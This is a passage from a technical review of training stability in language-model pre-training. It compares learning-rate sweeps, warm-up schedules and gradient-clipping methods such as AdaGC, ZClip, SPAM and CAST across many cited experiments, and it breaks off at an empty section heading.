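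The advantage survives mini-batch noise if the noise is mild. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) shows that, with proper clipping, L₁ only adds a term to the computation that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs. But with noise, lowering the clipping threshold c can increase bias even as it allows a higher learning rate. The theorem of Koloskova and colleagues allows learning rates up to 1/[9(L₀ + cL₁)]. If L₀ and L₁ are both 1, cutting c from 10 to 1 raises that limit from 1/99 to 1/18. If the noise level σ is below 1, the same cut makes the possible bias ten times larger.

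Crawshaw and colleagues found that two small transformers also seemed to satisfy the condition. Its constants differed greatly between layers, so a single global norm may be a poor guide to the curvature of any one layer. More local clipping can allow very large steps. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), a 130-million-parameter model trained with SGD at a learning rate of 100 reached a validation loss of 3.24, against 3.11 with Adam. The SGD run required two kinds of clipping, one on each layer's update and one on the output layer's update for each token. With only one of them, the best loss was 4.52, and training diverged at a learning rate of 5.

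*Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (Pan and Li, 2023) gives another reason why local clipping helps. In a translation model, a small fraction of the gradient's entries caused most of the curvature along SGD's step. Clipping the largest 10% of entries cut that curvature from 8.67 to 0.53. Global clipping cannot reduce this curvature for a single batch's gradient, because it shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

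### Heavy-tailed noise

Clipping also protects against extreme gradients. Noise is heavy-tailed when extreme values are so common that its variance is infinite. On the loss x²/2, the average squared error of unclipped SGD follows

E[xₜ₊₁²] = (1 − η)²E[xₜ²] + η²E[ξₜ²]

If the gradient noise ξₜ has infinite E[ξₜ²], the expected loss is infinite after one step, at any learning rate chosen in advance. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* to show that SGD can fail to converge. A typical run could still look healthy, because the infinite expectation comes from very rare, extremely large gradients. Clipping limits how much each gradient contributes, and the paper proves that clipped SGD converges at the best possible rate under such noise.

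This does not contradict the bias theorem, because the threshold in one of their main proofs rises as training continues. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Lᵅ Noise, Strong Guarantees*, studied what happens with a fixed threshold on convex losses. They describe the noise by a tail index α between 1 and 2, where a lower index means more extreme gradients. Once c is above σ, the unavoidable excess loss is proportional to

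σ^α / c^(α−1)

where σ now measures the scale of the heavy-tailed noise. No schedule of learning rates fixed in advance can remove this error in the worst case. At α = 2, a tenfold higher threshold reduces it tenfold, but at α = 1.2 the reduction is only 37%. Clipping is therefore most necessary under the same noise that makes its bias hardest to remove. Nekrasova and colleagues recover convergence by raising the threshold for longer runs, in proportion to the number of steps to the power 1/α. At α = 2, a run four times as long would need twice the threshold.

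Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found heavy-tailed gradient noise in BERT, an early transformer language model, but not in a standard image network. Their estimate of the noise variance in BERT had still not settled with nearly ten million samples. The noise became more concentrated as training went on. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also reports heavy tails in a small GPT-style model.

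*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports an estimated index near 2 in the attention matrices of a 287-million-parameter language model, but only 1.18 to 1.27 in one of the feed-forward matrices. These estimates come from individual gradient entries, but global clipping depends on the norm of the whole gradient. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues point out that noise can look heavy-tailed entry by entry and still have a well-concentrated norm, so the low figures are weak evidence about global clipping.

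A single σ is also a simplification. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that gradient noise in OLMo 2 models grew as the parameters moved away from their starting values.

### When clipped SGD beats unclipped SGD

Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *To Clip or not to Clip*, derived a test for whether clipping improves SGD, using linear regression with many input dimensions. The test depends on μ, the fraction of the average downhill movement that remains after clipping, and ν, the fraction of the gradient's average squared size that remains. Clipping raises the largest stable learning rate when μ/ν > 1. When SGD with and without clipping each use their best learning rate, clipping speeds up learning only if μ²/ν > 1.

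Clipping can make training more stable and still slow learning. With Gaussian data and noise, clipping prediction errors at one standard deviation gives μ = 0.68 and ν = 0.52. The largest stable learning rate rises by about 32%, but the best possible learning speed falls by about 10%. In this setting, Marshall and colleagues prove that no clipping threshold beats well-tuned SGD, although a tight enough threshold always makes training more stable.

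The result changes when most labels are exact and a few are badly wrong. Once the model is accurate enough, a large gradient usually comes from a bad label, so clipping at a well-chosen threshold removes more noise than signal, though a poor threshold can make training less stable than not clipping.

In these regression examples, clipping does not shift the point where training settles, because with bell-shaped inputs the average clipped gradient still points in the same direction as the true one. Clipping helps or hurts by changing the speed and noise of training. Together with the ±9 example, these cases show that the dispute is about whether rare, large gradients are mostly errors or mostly information. In a language model they could be either, since a corrupted document and an unusual but valuable one may both produce large gradients, and the norm alone does not distinguish them.

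### What changes under Adam

Koloskova and colleagues prove the bias theorem only for SGD. Adam also rescales gradients, but they note that it is not equivalent to clipped SGD. When SGD clips every gradient, each step has length exactly ηc, so halving the threshold is the same as halving the learning rate, an effect that Adam removes.

If clipping acts at every step, the gradient that enters Adam's averages is c·uₜ, where uₜ = gₜ/‖gₜ‖ has length 1. Ignoring the correction for early steps, which does not involve c, the averages are

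mₜ = c·(1 − β₁)·Σ β₁^(t−i)·uᵢ

vₜ = c²·(1 − β₂)·Σ β₂^(t−i)·uᵢ²

The sums run over all steps i up to t. The update is mₜ/√vₜ, so c cancels. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino, 2020) derives this for private training, which clips each example's gradient separately and adds noise in proportion to the threshold. In the paper's tests, thresholds of 0.1 and 1 gave images of similar quality, while a threshold of 100 gave worse ones. Constant clipping also occurs in ordinary language-model training. In *RMNP* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained with AdamW had its gradient clipped at every step.

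A very tight threshold still changes training, because it gives every batch equal weight. Suppose nine recent gradients have size 1 and a tenth has size 10, all with the same proportions across parameters, and replace Adam's running averages m and v with simple averages. Without clipping, the large gradient supplies 53% of the total size in m. It also raises √v to 3.3, so the nine ordinary gradients move the parameters less than a third as far as they would without it. Clipping at 1 cuts the large gradient's share to 10% and keeps √v at 1. Under Adam, clipping can therefore lengthen ordinary steps after an outlier. The smaller √v offsets the smaller m, and Pan and Li avoid part of this cancellation by clipping the gradient in m but not in v.

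Clipping can still bias training with Adam, even though Adam cancels the size of the threshold. If v changes slowly, Adam multiplies all nearby steps by almost the same number, so the ±9 example with c = 1 still settles near 0.89. The upper bound for clipped Adam-type methods in *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) includes a bias term that shrinks as the threshold rises.

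But Adam is more prone to bias than SGD even without clipping. With β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, it uses only the sign of each gradient, and the example settles at x = 1 without clipping. At normal settings, a large gradient still raises the running average that Adam divides by, which limits that gradient's effect on the step. Clipping therefore probably adds less bias to Adam than to SGD, though these theorems do not show how much less. Crawshaw and colleagues prove that a close relative of Adam can handle (L₀, L₁)-smoothness without explicit clipping, so the argument that clipping allows larger steps is also weaker for Adam.

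### Where the cancellation fails

The algebra holds only if every gradient in the averages shrinks by the same factor or every gradient has the same norm after clipping. A looser threshold that clips only some batches meets neither condition, so its exact value matters.

Sudden changes in gradient size also break the invariance, because Adam's two averages respond at different speeds. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a formula for the case where a steady gradient becomes k times larger. Late in a run, the update n steps after the change is larger by a factor of

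[1 + (k − 1)(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[1 + (k² − 1)(1 − β₂ⁿ)]

When gradient size jumps tenfold with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, updates grow to about 5.2 times their former size after 17 steps. With β₂ = 0.95, the average of squared gradients responds faster, and updates never exceed about 1.1 times their former size. A clipping threshold can keep the jump out of the averages, so clipping offers much more protection when β₂ = 0.999.

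*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) describes image models whose updates reached 12 to 20 times their median size when training collapsed. In these models, Adam's v averaged over about 1,000 steps. Gradient clipping worked poorly because the right threshold depended on the scale of the loss, which differed by a factor of 30 between data sets. Limiting each update, after Adam had computed it, to twice the recent median size prevented every collapse the researchers saw.

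The constant ε in Adam's formula does not shrink with the gradient. Multiplying every gradient by k has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/k, so very tight clipping makes ε more important. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) analyses how clipped gradients could approach a fixed ε as a model becomes wider. If a billion parameters share a clipped norm of 1 evenly, each has a gradient of about 3×10⁻⁵, far above the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸. Tightening the threshold c acts like lowering the learning rate only at extremes such as c = 0.001, where ε would shorten the steps by about 24%, or c = 0.0001, where it would shorten them by about 76%.

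## Experiments on learning rate and warm-up

Theory predicts that a low learning rate leaves a model undertrained, but not by how much. Researchers measure the effect with a learning-rate sweep, in which they train the same model several times, changing only the peak rate, and compare the final losses. In recent sweeps, a slight cut from the best rate raised the final loss very little, but a deep cut raised it a great deal.

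### One small model at five rates

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, swept the rate for a model with 85 million parameters, not counting its embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back). Each run used the same 40 billion characters of web text, or about 7.5 billion tokens when split with a vocabulary of 49,000 entries. The recipe was AdamW with cosine decay and clipping at 1.0. With a 24,000-entry vocabulary, the results were:

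| Peak learning rate | Share of the best rate | Final loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 2 | 3.156 | 0.015 |
| 0.0012 | 1 | 3.141 | 0 |
| 0.0006 | 1/2 | 3.179 | 0.038 |
| 0.00015 | 1/8 | 3.484 | 0.343 |
| 0.000075 | 1/16 | 3.779 | 0.638 |

An extra loss of 0.343 means the model typically gives the correct next word about 29% less probability. Chung and Kim repeated the sweep with three larger vocabularies and got nearly the same increases in loss, 0.34 to 0.35 at an eighth of the best learning rate and about 0.05 at half of it.

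The sweep was a side check in a study of vocabulary size. Chung and Kim's main experiments used a learning rate of 0.0006, which GPT-3's developers had used for a model of this size, but twice that rate did better in the sweep. The lower rate made the result worse by 0.038, almost as much as the 0.043 improvement they got at that rate by enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries.

One small model can show that lowering the learning rate reduces quality, and roughly how fast the loss in quality grows. The low-rate runs had enough data by the usual standard, since the model saw at least 60 tokens per parameter and the compute-optimal ratio is about 20. But the sweep has a single token budget, so it cannot show how the effect changes with longer training. Its rates are also far apart, and two small runs can differ by 0.01 because of their seeds alone, so the order of the top two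 rates is uncertain. No run failed, even at 0.0024, so the lower rates made the model worse without preventing any instability. The sweep also does not show where instability would begin.

### Larger models and the shape of the curve

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters at seven rates, on about 120 billion tokens each. For a given model and amount of data, the loss was close to a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate η:

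L(η) = Lₘᵢₙ + C·(log η − log η*)²

Here η* is the best rate and C sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Because log 8 is three times log 2, cutting the rate to an eighth should raise the loss nine times as much as halving it. Chung and Kim's figures for the smallest vocabulary fit this well. Halving the rate raised the loss by 0.038, from which the formula predicts increases of 0.34 at an eighth and 0.61 at a sixteenth. They measured 0.343 and 0.638. The agreement is partly luck, because for the other three vocabularies the same calculation gives about 0.44 at an eighth, but the measured increase was about 0.34.

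Loss changes little near the bottom of the parabola, so setting the learning rate slightly below the optimum does little harm. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sweep over four model sizes from 2 to 16 billion parameters, six learning rates and budgets of 30 to 480 billion tokens. The resulting formula predicted a best rate of about 5.5×10⁻⁴ for the 33-billion-parameter Laguna XS.2, and the team used 5×10⁻⁴ to be safe. On Chung and Kim's curve, a cut of that size would raise the loss by about 0.0007, too little to detect. XS.2 trained without stability problems, but the lower rate may not be the reason, because the team had also fixed several faults that had troubled its predecessor.

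The curve of loss against learning rate varies in steepness, so Chung and Kim's figures will not transfer exactly. Poolside excluded from its formula any case where the parabola was so flat that a tenfold error in the learning rate would raise the loss by less than 0.065. On Chung and Kim's curve, the same error would raise it by about 0.4.

Finding the bottom of the curve is harder. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another large language model, compares its learning-rate formula with Poolside's for the same optimiser and batch size. Its formula gave 5.1×10⁻⁴, while Poolside's gave about 3.2×10⁻⁴ after a rough correction for the different schedules. The fitted formula also depended strongly on which text the team used to measure the loss. A developer who borrowed the lower figure for a model whose best rate was the higher one would end up about 0.02 above the bottom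 of Chung and Kim's curve, without having meant to be cautious. A finer sweep on the developer's own model reduces this risk. *Dobb* (2026), a paper on a new optimiser, spaces its rates by a factor of 1.4, so the best rate is always within about 20% of a tested one.

Two common experimental designs make low learning rates look better than they are. Many schedules end at a tenth of the peak rate, so a run with a high peak also finishes at a high rate and keeps more noise in its final loss. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that this makes the best peak appear lower than it does when every run ends at the same small rate. Zhou and colleagues compared the runs in their sweep without decaying the rate, so noise that a decay would remove partly hid the progress made at high rates.

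### Lost speed or a worse endpoint

A run with a low learning rate can finish with a higher loss either because it needs more training to reach the same loss or because it would produce a worse model however long it trained. A sweep with a single token budget cannot distinguish between these causes.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a 208-million-parameter model at several budgets, from 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens, and swept the learning rate at each. The best peak rate fell in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.32, from about 0.015 for the shortest run to 0.006 for the longest. Because 0.006 was the best rate when training lasted longer, this is some evidence that at least part of the quality lost by using it in the shortest run came from slower training.

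Poolside found an exponent of −0.27, and Zhou and colleagues found −0.35. The three results imply that half the best learning rate would become the best rate if training were 7 to 14 times longer. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) uses a rule from optimisation theory in which the best peak rate is inversely proportional to the square root of training length, so training would need to be only four times longer.

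How the best learning rate changes with the amount of data depends on what else the experimenters tune. Poolside and Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed. *Predictable Scale* tuned it along with the learning rate and found that the best values of both rose with the amount of data. Larger batches have less gradient noise, which removes one reason for lowering the rate in a long run. A developer who can enlarge the batch may therefore find that a rate that is too low for a short run is even further below the best rate for a long one.

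Making up for slow progress at a low learning rate can also take many more tokens. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, as the fitted laws suggest, Chung and Kim's run at an eighth of the best rate would need about eight times as many tokens, or 60 billion, to match the run at the best rate. The OLMo 2 developers saw a lower rate catch up, but only after more than 200 billion tokens. A developer with a fixed training budget can't add those tokens, so the full effect of the slower progress counts as lost quality.

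None of these sweeps shows that a low rate leads to a permanently worse model. Poolside and Zhou and colleagues both fitted a formula that could in principle separate the two costs. For each learning rate, they described the loss after D tokens as

L(D) = L₀ + A·D^(−γ)

The second term shrinks as training continues. L₀ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, so a higher L₀ at lower learning rates would mean a worse endpoint. But Zhou and colleagues extrapolated only from 120 to 500 billion tokens, and Poolside from 480 to 960 billion. Curves over such short ranges are weak evidence about L₀.

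### Cutting the rate to stop spikes

The high rates mostly worked in these sweeps, but *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* describes a case where the usual rate failed. The MIST models, which have up to 1.8 billion parameters, learn chemistry by filling in hidden parts of molecules written as text. When their training loss jumped and did not recover, the team tested several possible causes. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic or different hardware made no difference, and stronger weight decay only delayed the spikes. Models with fewer than ten layers did not spike.

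In MIST, sharply cutting the learning rate prevented the spikes but slowed convergence and raised the final loss. The team does not report the size of the cut or of the rise in loss. They instead lowered β₂ and normalised the inputs to each layer's components rather than their outputs. With these changes, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without the sharp cut, at a peak learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, which the team chose with a fitted formula for the best settings.

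The quality lost to a lower learning rate is harder to see when every model in a comparison uses that rate. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed the feed-forward networks that follow attention from some transformer layers and enlarged them in others, keeping the total parameter count the same. Some runs spiked, so the team lowered the learning rate for every model. Their best designs, which concentrated the networks in the middle 70% of layers, beat the standard model on several benchmarks.

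Using the same learning rate for every model can bias such a comparison. If only some of the altered models spiked at the original rate and the standard model would have trained safely, the fix lowers the standard model's quality unnecessarily and makes the altered designs look better. The bias could also go the other way if an altered design benefits more from a high rate. Ikeda and colleagues report each score as a percentage change from the standard model, so a loss of quality shared equally by all the models doesn't appear in the results, and an unequal loss looks like an effect of the design. Some of the differences are small enough for this to matter. For example, one altered 285-million-parameter model beat the standard one by only 0.23% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. A learning-rate sweep for the standard model and the best altered one would show whether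 the ranking holds.

### Raising the rate in the middle of a run

In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did the opposite and raised the learning rate during training. They used Muon, an optimiser that replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a matrix that has roughly equal strength in every direction. They left out Muon's usual momentum and used AdamW for the parameters that Muon did not update.

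They trained a 22-million-parameter model for 4,000 steps at a peak Muon rate of 0.04, then copied it into three branches with rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The branches kept these rates until step 6,400 and decayed them to a tenth by step 8,000. A 130-million-parameter model branched at step 7,000 and trained for 5,000 more steps. The immediate effect of a Muon step at the branching point was:

| Muon learning rate | Average change in loss, 22M model | Average change in loss, 130M model |
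|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.020 | −0.019 |
| 0.04 | −0.0003 | −0.002 |
| 0.08 | +0.152 | +0.133 |

Judged by that step, halving the learning rate was clearly the best choice and doubling it was harmful. But 1,000 steps after the rate doubled, the average step in the larger model no longer raised the loss, and after the final decay, the doubled-rate branch had a lower validation loss in both models. A rise in loss just after an increase in the learning rate is therefore not enough reason to reverse the increase.

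The experiment used small models, a single seed for the 22-million-parameter branches, and only one higher rate, 0.08. It shows that 0.04 was too low for the rest of these runs, but a much higher rate could still have made them diverge. All branches spent their first thousands of steps at 0.04 or below, so the comparison does not show whether the low early rate itself reduced model quality.

### Limits that end

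Learning-rate warm-up is the most common temporary restraint, and it usually lasts for only a small part of the run. Zhou and colleagues warmed up for 1,000 of 30,000 steps, and *Dobb* warmed up for the first 10% of each run. MIST set its warm-up to 667 steps using the rule 2/(1 − β₂), with β₂ = 0.997. At that setting, an Adam-style running estimate of gradient size reflects roughly the last 333 steps, so the learning rate reaches its peak only after the estimate has had time to settle.

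Warm-up slows training only slightly. A linear warm-up of 500 steps loses the equivalent of 250 steps at the full rate. Under the law fitted by Tissue and colleagues, that would raise the predicted loss of a 20,000-step run by about 0.001, if the law also held during warm-up. Halving the rate after step 500 for the rest of the run raises the predicted loss by 0.048. In their sweeps, Wortsman and colleagues also found that longer warm-ups reduced both learning-rate sensitivity and loss, especially in their larger models.

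Sequence-length warm-up starts training on short stretches of text and steadily lengthens them to the full size. Li, Zhang and He (2022), in *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, used it because they found that instability in GPT-2 training coincided with extreme variance in the gradients, and that long sequences contributed to that variance, mainly at the start. With this warm-up, GPT-2 models of 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters trained stably with batches eight times larger and a learning rate four times higher. They needed up to 2.2 times fewer tokens to match or beat the original results.

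Their test on a 125-million-parameter GPT-3 model comes closest to comparing a temporary limit with a permanent one. Using a tenth of the original data, they raised the batch size eightfold and the learning rate fortyfold. Training diverged without sequence-length warm-up. Permanently lowering the learning rate made it stable, but the model kept only 95% of the original recipe's accuracy across 11 tasks. With the high rate and sequence-length warm-up, which is temporary, it kept 99%. The model was small, and a slow start is especially harmful with so little data, so the advantage of warm-up may be smaller in a longer run.

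Warm-up limits the learning rate only temporarily, so it doesn't protect against spikes later in training. *K2-Horizon* reports that in six runs with a constant peak rate, between 43% and 67% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. An even spread would put 40% there, so many spikes came long after warm-up had ended. In a seventh run, which used cosine decay, 91% came in that early part. The falling rate probably suppressed later spikes, although this was also the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters. Runs that hold a high rate for most of training therefore need lasting protection, such as QK-norm, which widens the range of usable rates.

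Another option is to limit the learning rate only when a spike occurs. The Ling team, in *Every FLOP Counts*, first skipped the update that caused the spike and returned its data to later batches. If the spike continued, an automatic rule lowered the learning rate for the affected step only. Such a brief reduction barely changes the sum of the learning rates, so it should sacrifice almost no progress. The team reports steadier benchmark gains from the whole procedure but does not separate the effects of lowering the rate and skipping updates.

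## Experiments on gradient clipping

Even clipping every gradient made almost no difference to model quality in a 2022 experiment by Crawshaw and colleagues. They used Adam to train a 16-layer GPT-2-style model of about 50 million parameters on Wikipedia text, once without clipping and once with a global threshold of 0.25, a quarter of the usual setting, which clipped every batch. The clipped model finished with a perplexity of 27.92 and the unclipped one with 27.97. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and the difference in loss was only 0.002.

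With only one run of each, a difference this small doesn't show that clipping helped, but it makes it unlikely that clipping did much harm in this setting. Training loss was slightly worse with clipping, at 2.79 against 2.76. Both models were trained on the same 103 million tokens 200 times and fit that text far better than new text, on which their loss was about 3.33. Under those conditions, a slightly worse fit to the training text may do no harm. Large language models are usually trained with much less repetition, so the 0.03 increase in training loss might carry over to their validation loss.

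In theory, the effect should be small here, because clipping gave every gradient the same norm and Adam cancels out any constant reduction in gradient size. This prediction doesn't extend to other optimisers, or to limits that change a gradient's direction as well as reducing its norm.

### When tight limits hurt

Value clipping limits each gradient entry separately to a fixed range, which can change the entries' relative sizes. Wang and colleagues limited every entry to ±0.001 while training Llama-2 7B. The model averaged 48.4% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.7% under global clipping with a threshold of 1, and training had nine loss spikes instead of three.

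A tight limit also did harm when it acted on singular values, which measure the strength of a matrix gradient along its separate directions. *CAST* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of its clipping method that kept these values below a fixed threshold. With AdamW, this version ended with a validation loss of 1.9215, compared with 1.8962 for ordinary global clipping at 1. Starting with a threshold of 10 and lowering it during the run reduced the loss to 1.9034, so part of the damage probably came from clipping too tightly early on.

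*Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) reports a mixed result for a less common kind of fine-tuning that saves memory by not computing gradients directly. This method shifts all the parameters slightly along a random direction, measures how steeply the loss on each example changes, and moves the parameters along that direction in proportion to the average slope. Clipping limits each example's slope to between −c and c before averaging.

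On SNLI, a test of how one sentence relates to another, clipping raised the accuracy of a RoBERTa language model from 80.7% to 83.2%. But at c = 10 the loss rose from 0.45 to 0.70, and the clipped models were overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.02 without clipping.

Both effects come from giving less weight to examples with large gradients. On average, an example whose gradient has norm G gets a weight of 2Φ(c/G) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An example with G = c gets a weight of 0.68 and contributes 0.68c to the step. Making its gradient ten times as large cuts the weight to 0.08, so its contribution rises only to 0.80c.

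Many of the most frequently clipped examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. Clipping reduces the influence of wrong labels, which helps accuracy. When Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the training data, clipping raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%. But clipping also reduces the influence of ambiguous examples, which normally discourage overconfident predictions, so it leaves the model overconfident.

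The optimiser matters too. The zeroth-order method does not divide by gradient size, and it reached its best accuracy only where the learning rate times the clipping threshold c was 0.0005, so a threshold ten times smaller needed a learning rate ten times higher. Much of that adjustment is unnecessary with Adam, which does divide by gradient size. With ordinary SGD and true gradients, a wide range of thresholds worked on SNLI. In single runs, the best accuracy was 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% when clipping each example and 88.6% when clipping the whole batch.

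Clipping the batch average also gave almost no gain in the zeroth-order method, with 81.1% against 80.9% without clipping. Language-model pre-training normally clips the batch average, so the changes in accuracy and confidence from clipping individual examples are weak evidence about how clipping affects pre-training.

### How adaptive rules find outliers

A fixed threshold can become too loose as gradients shrink during training. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the average norm falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A threshold of 1 clips an early gradient of norm 1.2 but later leaves one of 0.9 unclipped, even though it is 4.5 times the new average. Adaptive rules avoid this by comparing each gradient with recent ones.

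**AdaGC**, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps a separate running average γ for each tensor, a block of parameters such as one weight matrix. If the norm of the tensor's gradient exceeds 1.04γ, AdaGC scales it down to 1.04γ. It then updates the average:

γ ← 0.99γ + 0.01 × (norm after clipping)

For the first 100 steps, while gradient norms are large and falling, it uses global clipping with a threshold of 1 and sets γ to the smallest norm so far.

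A limit only 4% above the average will clip much ordinary variation as well as outliers. The average is also below the true mean because it is computed from clipped norms. If a tensor's norms were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the limit would settle at about 0.88 of the mean and AdaGC would clip about 73% of steps. The limit can rise by at most 0.04% per step, so it would need over 1,700 steps to catch up with a lasting doubling of the norm. AdaGC may therefore come close to giving each tensor's gradient a constant norm in practice.

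**ZClip** uses the norm of the whole model's gradient. It tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ, with a weight of 0.97 on the past, and calculates how unusual the current norm is:

z = (‖g‖ − μ)/σ

ZClip clips a gradient when its norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations (σ) above the running mean (μ). If the norm is z standard deviations above the mean, ZClip reduces it to μ + (2.5²/z)σ, so more extreme gradients end up closer to the mean. For example, if μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.05, a gradient of norm 0.9 has z = 14, and ZClip reduces its norm to 0.222. ZClip then updates μ and σ using only the reduced norm, so a spike cannot raise the clipping threshold much for later steps.

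If gradient norms were exactly normally distributed, a z-score threshold of 2.5 would flag about 0.6% of ordinary steps. Kumar and colleagues found heavier tails early in training and a roughly normal distribution later, so the threshold probably flags more ordinary steps at the start.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, test every entry of the gradient separately. **SPAM** uses Adam's own running average v of squared gradients and treats an entry g as a spike if

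g²/v > 5,000

SPAM clips a gradient entry to √(5,000v), keeping its sign, where v is Adam's running average of that entry's squared gradient. An entry therefore has to be about 71 times its typical size to be clipped. Every 500 steps, SPAM also resets both of Adam's running averages to zero to remove the effects of earlier spikes. In a simulation with β₂ = 0.999, a single spike still affected v after more than 170 steps.

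SPAM raises the learning rate gradually over the 150 steps after each reset, because results were much worse without this warm-up. These warm-ups take up 30% of training. Resetting more often than every 500 steps worsened the results in a 130-million-parameter model, as did setting the spike threshold too low.

**CAST** allows for the fact that a matrix gradient can be extreme in one direction and normal in the others. It first divides each entry by a typical size for its row and column, which it estimates from AdamW's v. Rows that always have large gradients then do not look like outliers. Next, it replaces each singular value s with

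s/√(1 + (s/τ)²)

where τ is 1.3 times a running average of the matrix's largest singular value after clipping. Finally, it restores the original scale of the rows and columns. With τ = 1.3, a singular value of 10 becomes 1.29 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.47. Shrinking the whole matrix enough to turn the 10 into 1.29 would also cut the 0.5 to 0.06. CAST has no sharp boundary between ordinary and extreme values, although it leaves a matrix alone when all its singular values are safely below τ.

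### Gains in the developers' own tests

Wang and colleagues report that AdaGC improved average accuracy over global clipping by 1.32 percentage points on Llama-2 7B, 1.27 on Mixtral 8×1B and 2.48 on ERNIE 10B-A1.4B. The last two models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. AdaGC also cut the number of loss spikes to 0 on all three models, from 3, 52 and 2 respectively.

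The size of these gains depends on how the baselines were set up. For ERNIE, the baseline set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁵, which makes training more prone to spikes. With ε at the common value of 10⁻⁸, global clipping scored 28.09% after 350 billion tokens, 0.10 points below AdaGC. That lead is doubtful, because the five benchmark scores listed for the 10⁻⁸ baseline average 29.29%, which would put the baseline 1.1 points ahead. Either the published average or one of the scores must be wrong. After a trillion tokens, AdaGC led the same baseline by 0.21 points.

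The Mixtral comparison used β₂ = 0.999, where global clipping had more problems with spikes than at 0.95. On Llama-2 7B, Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of AdaGC's two settings and chose one by its benchmark scores, but they tested global clipping only at a threshold of 1. The chosen combination beat global clipping by 1.32 points. The 12 AdaGC runs averaged 50.54%, which is 0.85 points above global clipping, and one of them did worse than global clipping.

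AdaGC led by only 0.01 points on a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama-2, and by 0.14 points when the same model used the Muon optimiser, where neither method had spikes. On Qwen3-1.7B, which already had QK-norm, it gained 1.95 points and spikes fell from 54 to 1. AdaGC also needs less communication between chips than global clipping does. This saved 4.5% of the computing time on Llama-2 7B, so a comparison at equal tokens slightly understates AdaGC's advantage.

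In an ablation, which changed one part of the method at a time, Wang and colleagues compared per-tensor averages with a single adaptive threshold for the whole model. The final loss was 2.9639 with per-tensor averages and 2.9712 with the single threshold, which left one spike. The 0.007 difference in loss is small enough that it could be random variation between runs. Fixed thresholds for each tensor, set in proportion to its size, also reduced spikes but noticeably slowed convergence. Using an adaptive threshold therefore seems to matter more than using a separate one for each tensor.

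Kumar and colleagues ran a fairer kind of comparison for ZClip, because they swept the learning rate for both methods. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, with these final training losses:

| Peak learning rate | Fixed threshold of 1 | ZClip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | **2.14** |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.0007 | 2.29 | 2.20 |
| 0.0005 | **2.27** | 2.24 |
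| 0.0003 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |

ZClip's training loss was 0.13 lower than fixed-threshold clipping's when each method used its best learning rate. The gain was only 0.03 at the fixed threshold's best rate, and there was no gain at the lowest rate, so most of the benefit came from making a higher learning rate usable. With ZClip, learning-rate sensitivity, calculated from these losses, fell from about 1.18 to 0.64. The remaining sensitivity is mostly due to the highest rate, where both methods failed. Both used β₂ = 0.999, which leaves Adam more exposed to sudden gradient jumps than 0.95 does, so the gain might be smaller at 0.95.

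Huang and colleagues also swept the learning rate for each method. They trained four models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and global clipping at a threshold of 1 beat unclipped Adam in all of them. For the largest model, clipping lowered perplexity from 16.13 to 15.22, or about 0.06 in loss. SPAM lowered it further, to 14.66. Its advantage over global clipping ranged from 0.09 in loss for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest.

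Huang and colleagues tested learning rates only up to 0.001, which may have been too low for Adam. At 130 million parameters, they got a perplexity of 24.91 with Adam and 23.36 with SPAM. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports 22.46 for a model of the same size and family, trained on the same data source with Adam at a learning rate of 0.003. That run used 18% more tokens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better tuning of Adam could remove much of SPAM's advantage.

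### Tests by competing teams

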